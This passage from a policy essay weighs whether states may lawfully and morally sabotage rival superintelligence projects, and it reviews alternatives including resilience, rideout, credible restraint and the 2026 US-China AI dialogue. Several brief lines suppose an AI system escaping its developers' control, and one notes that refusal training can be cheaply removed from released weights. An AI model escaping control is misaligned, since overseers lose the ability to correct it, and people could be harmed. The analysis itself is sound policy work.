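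A country that signed MIRI's draft treaty would consent in advance to certain attacks on its own projects, although lawyers would argue over whether it could later withdraw that consent. The treaty would not bind countries that didn't sign, and its members could not authorize one another to attack them. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force protects every state, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty.

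The draft tries to get around this by appealing to self-defense. *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, from the earlier version, cites Article 51 of the Charter and says that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions." The members' promise not to retaliate would settle the matter among themselves, but if a country they had bombed brought a case, the court would not have to accept their reading of self-defense. Members that helped with an unlawful strike would share responsibility for it. For the same reason, Schmitt and his co-authors thought Britain had to refuse the use of its air bases against Iran.

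A broad treaty could change the law more slowly. If nearly all states came to treat superintelligence as a danger that justified force, and acted accordingly, that view might become part of customary law.

### Self-defense or aggression?

An illegal attack can still be morally right. Many people defended NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorized, as "illegal but legitimate" because it was meant to stop atrocities in Kosovo. A defender of attacks on AI projects could make the same kind of argument.

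Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and colleagues as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," and reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They argue that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. But the threat is still coercive even if the other state coerced first, and under MAIM a government could make it alone. The underlying disagreement is about whether seeking superintelligence wrongs other countries badly enough to justify force before it has harmed anyone.

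Preserving the balance of power is a weak moral ground for attacking first. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer rejects it because states are always gaining and losing strength, and growing stronger does not by itself injure anyone. He also thinks the *Caroline* test is too strict. He would allow a first strike when another state shows a clear intent to injure, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. He defends Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt by these standards.

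An AI project could easily meet Walzer's third condition and perhaps the second, but the first, an intent to injure, is harder to meet. A government that announced it would use superintelligence to subjugate its rivals would meet it. A government that promised to cure diseases would not, even if its rivals had good reason to doubt the promise, because those doubts would make their fear reasonable without showing that it intended to injure them.

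In "Preventive War" (2004), the philosopher David Luban argues that a general permission to attack growing threats would make wars far more common, because so many states could claim it against one another. He makes a narrow exception for attacks on rogue states, which combine militarism, a violent record and a growing capacity to do harm. A coalition might be able to use this exception to justify striking an aggressive dictatorship's secret cluster. Under MAIM, however, the world's two strongest rivals have the general permission.

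### Does imposing a risk make a project a fair target?

A different argument does not depend on hostile intent. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a person who is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others is liable to defensive harm, meaning that necessary and proportionate force against them does not wrong them. In his example, a careful driver's well-maintained car suddenly swerves toward a pedestrian. The driver is hardly to blame but chose an activity known to carry a small risk, so McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may use even lethal force in self-defense.

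AI developers who knowingly accept a chance of killing everyone seem more responsible than that driver. But the driver's car is already heading for the pedestrian, while a project that has not yet lost control of its AI is more like a car still in its lane. The possibility that some motorist might crash does not justify shooting motorists at random. The argument gets stronger as the risk grows and as fewer chances remain to stop the project later, so it depends on the same uncertain forecasts as the rest of the case for attacking.

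Liability also differs from person to person. An executive who chose to take the risk may be liable, but a security guard or an electrician probably isn't, and people living near the power plant certainly aren't. McMahan's main worry about preventive war is that it kills people who have not yet done anything to make themselves liable. Destroying chips in an empty building is much easier to justify. A government could warn the staff to leave before bombing the site, but the staff might take a copy of the weights.

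Even when a project is liable to attack, the attack must do less harm than it prevents. In an invented case, a project has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a strike would halve that chance. The strike would save 40 million lives on average, but a 2 percent chance of it starting a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people would cancel the whole gain. Both sides of the calculation involve small probabilities of enormous harm, which nobody can measure well.

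The attacker's own conduct also matters. If a project is a fair target because it endangers the world, so are the projects of a state racing to build the same thing. Such a state might still be right to stop a greater danger, but it could not claim to be an innocent bystander. The members of Yudkowsky's coalition would have a better claim, because they would first have given up their own large training runs. Countries with no frontier AI projects could make that claim today, but few of them could carry out an attack.

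## What do critics and governments propose instead?

Most of MAIM's critics agree that fear could drive a government to attack a rival's AI project, but they would rather reduce that fear than organize the attacks. A state might be less afraid if it could survive its rival's lead, or if the leading state could show that it wouldn't use its lead to crush others.

### Surviving a rival's lead

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. They would work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists designing biological weapons with AI. The United States would also avoid using new AI tools in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate other countries.

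Mazarr expects little from promises alone, because the two governments barely trust each other. He also proposes three steps the United States could take by itself. It could learn as much as possible about AI projects in China and elsewhere, and it could keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it could prepare to withstand attacks and accidents by hiding, dispersing and hardening AI sites, improving cybersecurity, training the public, and planning how to run essential services when some systems have failed.

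He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, the nuclear peace came from each side's ability to strike back after an attack, not from a constant threat to strike first. He wants the United States to keep many ways of retaliating, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence.

The plan depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly. Mazarr expects it to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields years before others. Even a brilliant design for a weapon would have to be tested and manufactured. On this view, there is no single moment when a rival must strike or lose everything. The greater danger is a series of smaller disasters, such as a homemade pathogen, an attack on the power grid or an AI system that escapes control. Resilience would help with all of these, whoever caused them.

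Mazarr concedes that his argument would change if one profound threshold appeared. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. That estimate makes it riskier to count on a slow transition, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

His plan also has no way to stop a reckless project. The United States would have promised not to interfere, so if Chinese developers were about to lose control of a dangerous system, it could only prepare for the consequences. Preparation could save many lives in an epidemic, but it would be useless against the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky expects.

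Another RAND proposal relies less on promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow a term from nuclear planning, where a country "rides out" an attack by absorbing it before responding. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

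The earlier bargaining example shows how this could prevent a war. In that example, two states divide 100 now and 300 later, a war costs each of them 20, and the state about to fall behind can expect 180 from attacking at once. But suppose it would still have a one-in-three chance of winning a later war. That war would be worth 80 to it (a third of 300, minus the cost of 20), so if the leader handed over the whole 100 today, the weaker state would do as well by waiting as by attacking. This could work even if the weaker state didn't match its rival, as long as it didn't become helpless.

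Defending against weapons that nobody has invented yet will be difficult and may require AI as good as the AI that designed them. The United States currently leads in AI, so China is more likely to fear a decisive disadvantage and to need such defenses. China would have less reason to attack American data centers if it could withstand an American lead, but few American officials would want to help it do so.

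### Protected or exposed?

Hardening makes a project safer from attack, but it also removes the vulnerability that MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation." They think a bunker can be a sign of hostile intent, while Mazarr thinks it would give rivals a reason to give up on attacking. Satellite images of the construction site can't show whether the owner's intentions are hostile.

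If only one side hardened its projects against attack, it could race toward superintelligence with little fear of interruption. If both did, there would probably be fewer attacks, but neither could stop the other from doing something reckless. People who mainly fear a war between the United States and China therefore have good reason to prefer protected data centers, while those who mainly fear losing control of AI may want data centers left vulnerable, even at some risk of war.

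Secrecy is also a problem for Mazarr's plan. He wants the United States to reassure China through transparency while hiding parts of its AI infrastructure. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese projects, which China would have the same reason to hide.

A state could try to combine the two approaches by protecting everything except its largest training sites. It would harden its nuclear forces, military communications, power grid and hospitals so that it could survive a rival's lead, but leave its biggest data centers where other states could monitor and attack them. This would reduce the fear of domination while preserving the means to stop a dangerous project. The owners of those data centers would probably object to leaving them exposed.

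### Could the leader prove its restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suppose that the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else. They ask how it could convince other countries that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling." They think this kind of reassurance deserves to be compared with other ways to prevent a war, but they don't claim it is the best one.

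They identify two main difficulties. A penalty that seems huge today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. And even if today's leaders are sincere, they may change their minds once domination becomes easy, or their successors may not be sincere.

The first difficulty rules out many ordinary gestures of goodwill. Suppose, using invented numbers for their model, that an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals. If it spends 30 now to look peaceful, that money is gone whatever it does later, so it would still gain 100 by dominating them. It would gladly spend the 30 to avoid being attacked in the meantime. If it instead loses 30 only when it breaks its promise, it still gains 70 by breaking it. The promise becomes credible only when the penalty reaches 100.

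The penalty for breaking a public promise is rarely that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States came out ahead, and foreign governments could do little to a country that dominated them. A reputation for restraint would help, but it is easily damaged. On February 28, 2026, five days after the date on the paper, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran while mediators still expected more talks.

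Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would each be too weak alone:

- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But models don't follow these documents reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse a request.
- Congress could demand a say before the United States attacks first. The wording would matter, because a bill proposed in 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. An attack carried out by AI might involve no soldiers and end within hours.
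- The Pentagon can limit what it tells Congress about its most secret weapons programs to a handful of members and staff. It could give up that option for weapons developed with AI, though the announcement might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

They also consider more drastic commitments, such as the United States keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

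Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The United States would then have to prove that it had few ordinary weapons, and that it couldn't trigger the new ones by faking an attack. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a particular border would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location.

The United States could also set up an automatic penalty for itself if it strikes first, such as a switch that cuts the power to its military data centers. A false alarm would weaken the country even though it had done nothing wrong. According to the paper, China may already have a cruder version of this switch, because the hacking group known as Volt Typhoon has broken into American infrastructure.

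Like MAIM, the foreign chip store and the power switch would deliberately make American AI vulnerable. But the United States would have agreed to it, and the trigger would be an attack on another country rather than the development of superintelligence. Patell and Guest think the US government is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

They are more hopeful about a less extreme situation, because a rival may not need complete reassurance if it doubts that AI can provide a decisive advantage or that the United States will be the one to get it. In the bargaining example, the weaker state gets 200 from an even split, 60 if the leader later crushes it, and 180 if it attacks first. It should hold back if it sees no more than a one-in-seven chance of being crushed. A state that is certain the leader will have the power to crush it therefore needs strong evidence of restraint.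 If it sees only a 30 percent chance that the leader will gain that power, it can accept nearly even odds that the leader would abuse it.

The promise also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. But even a sincere promise covers only what the American government would choose to do, so it wouldn't protect China from an American system that has escaped its developers' control.

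### Do threats have to come first?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would probably reject a halt to development unless they could detect and stop violations, and that governments won't hurry to accept verification "without a strong cause." The threat of sabotage is meant to give governments that cause, and later to enforce the agreement.

The case for enforcement is the stronger part of this reply. Promises like those in Mazarr's plan would be worth more if breaking them had consequences, and MIRI's draft agreement also keeps force in reserve. But states can agree on the consequences when they sign, without threatening each other first.

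Pressure is less certain to produce inspections. Iran came close to an agreement on its uranium after months of bombing, but it has shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack by mistake. A government that suspicious might see a request for inspections as a way to choose targets.

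### Deterring attacks on American AI

A government planning to sabotage foreign AI projects would have good reason to keep that secret, so public statements are a poor guide to whether any government has such a policy. In the United States, public discussion is more often about how to deter other countries from attacking American AI.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts rated a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI among the ten most important priorities. An October 2024 national security memorandum had already made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services. But the government had made no clear commitments about how it would respond to an attack on a private AI company, and no office was responsible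 for developing them.

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, and a shorter public warning that leaves the exact response vague. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic penalties, which would avoid the legal problems of threatening force. The United States can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. The strategy would therefore need a plan for how to act when the accused country denies responsibility.

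This is also deterrence, but aimed at the saboteur. If it worked, China would be less willing to disable a dangerous American project, and MAIM would restrain the United States less. A government could still adopt both policies, punishing attacks on its own projects while preparing to attack those of its rivals. If the United States and China both did so, sabotage would be more likely to bring retaliation.

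### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington, the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

After the September visit, the two governments made written commitments in separate statements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both a day later but used the term "AI" throughout, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence"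 is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't mean that the talks are limited to superintelligence.

Hours before the White House published its statement, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments' statements match closely enough to show that both accepted the dialogue and the channel. The passages on AI set no limits on development and do not mention inspections. They neither threaten to sabotage AI projects nor promise not to.

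The incident channel could help if an AI agent or a third country attacked one side and made the other look responsible. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government also can't report an incident that the company responsible hasn't noticed. Even when one side uses the channel, the other may not answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

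The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This spoken account from one official is weaker evidence of a commitment than the statements both governments published in September.

Bessent's descriptions of the agreement also vary. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first referred to "any military decisions" and later only to launching a "major military operation." The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the rule would work. The rule would make an automated launch less likely in a crisis, but it concerns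 how armies use AI, so a government could follow it and still race to build superintelligence.

The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that it threatens humanity.

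These contacts give some support to both sides of the argument about threats. The ChinaTechNews article links the September agreement to weeks of public calls for stricter regulation, which suggests that concern about AI can lead the two governments to cooperate without a threat of sabotage. But so far they have agreed only to measures that involve very little sacrifice. Inspections would require them to show a rival what they are building, and Hendrycks and Khoja claim that governments won't do that until they are under pressure.
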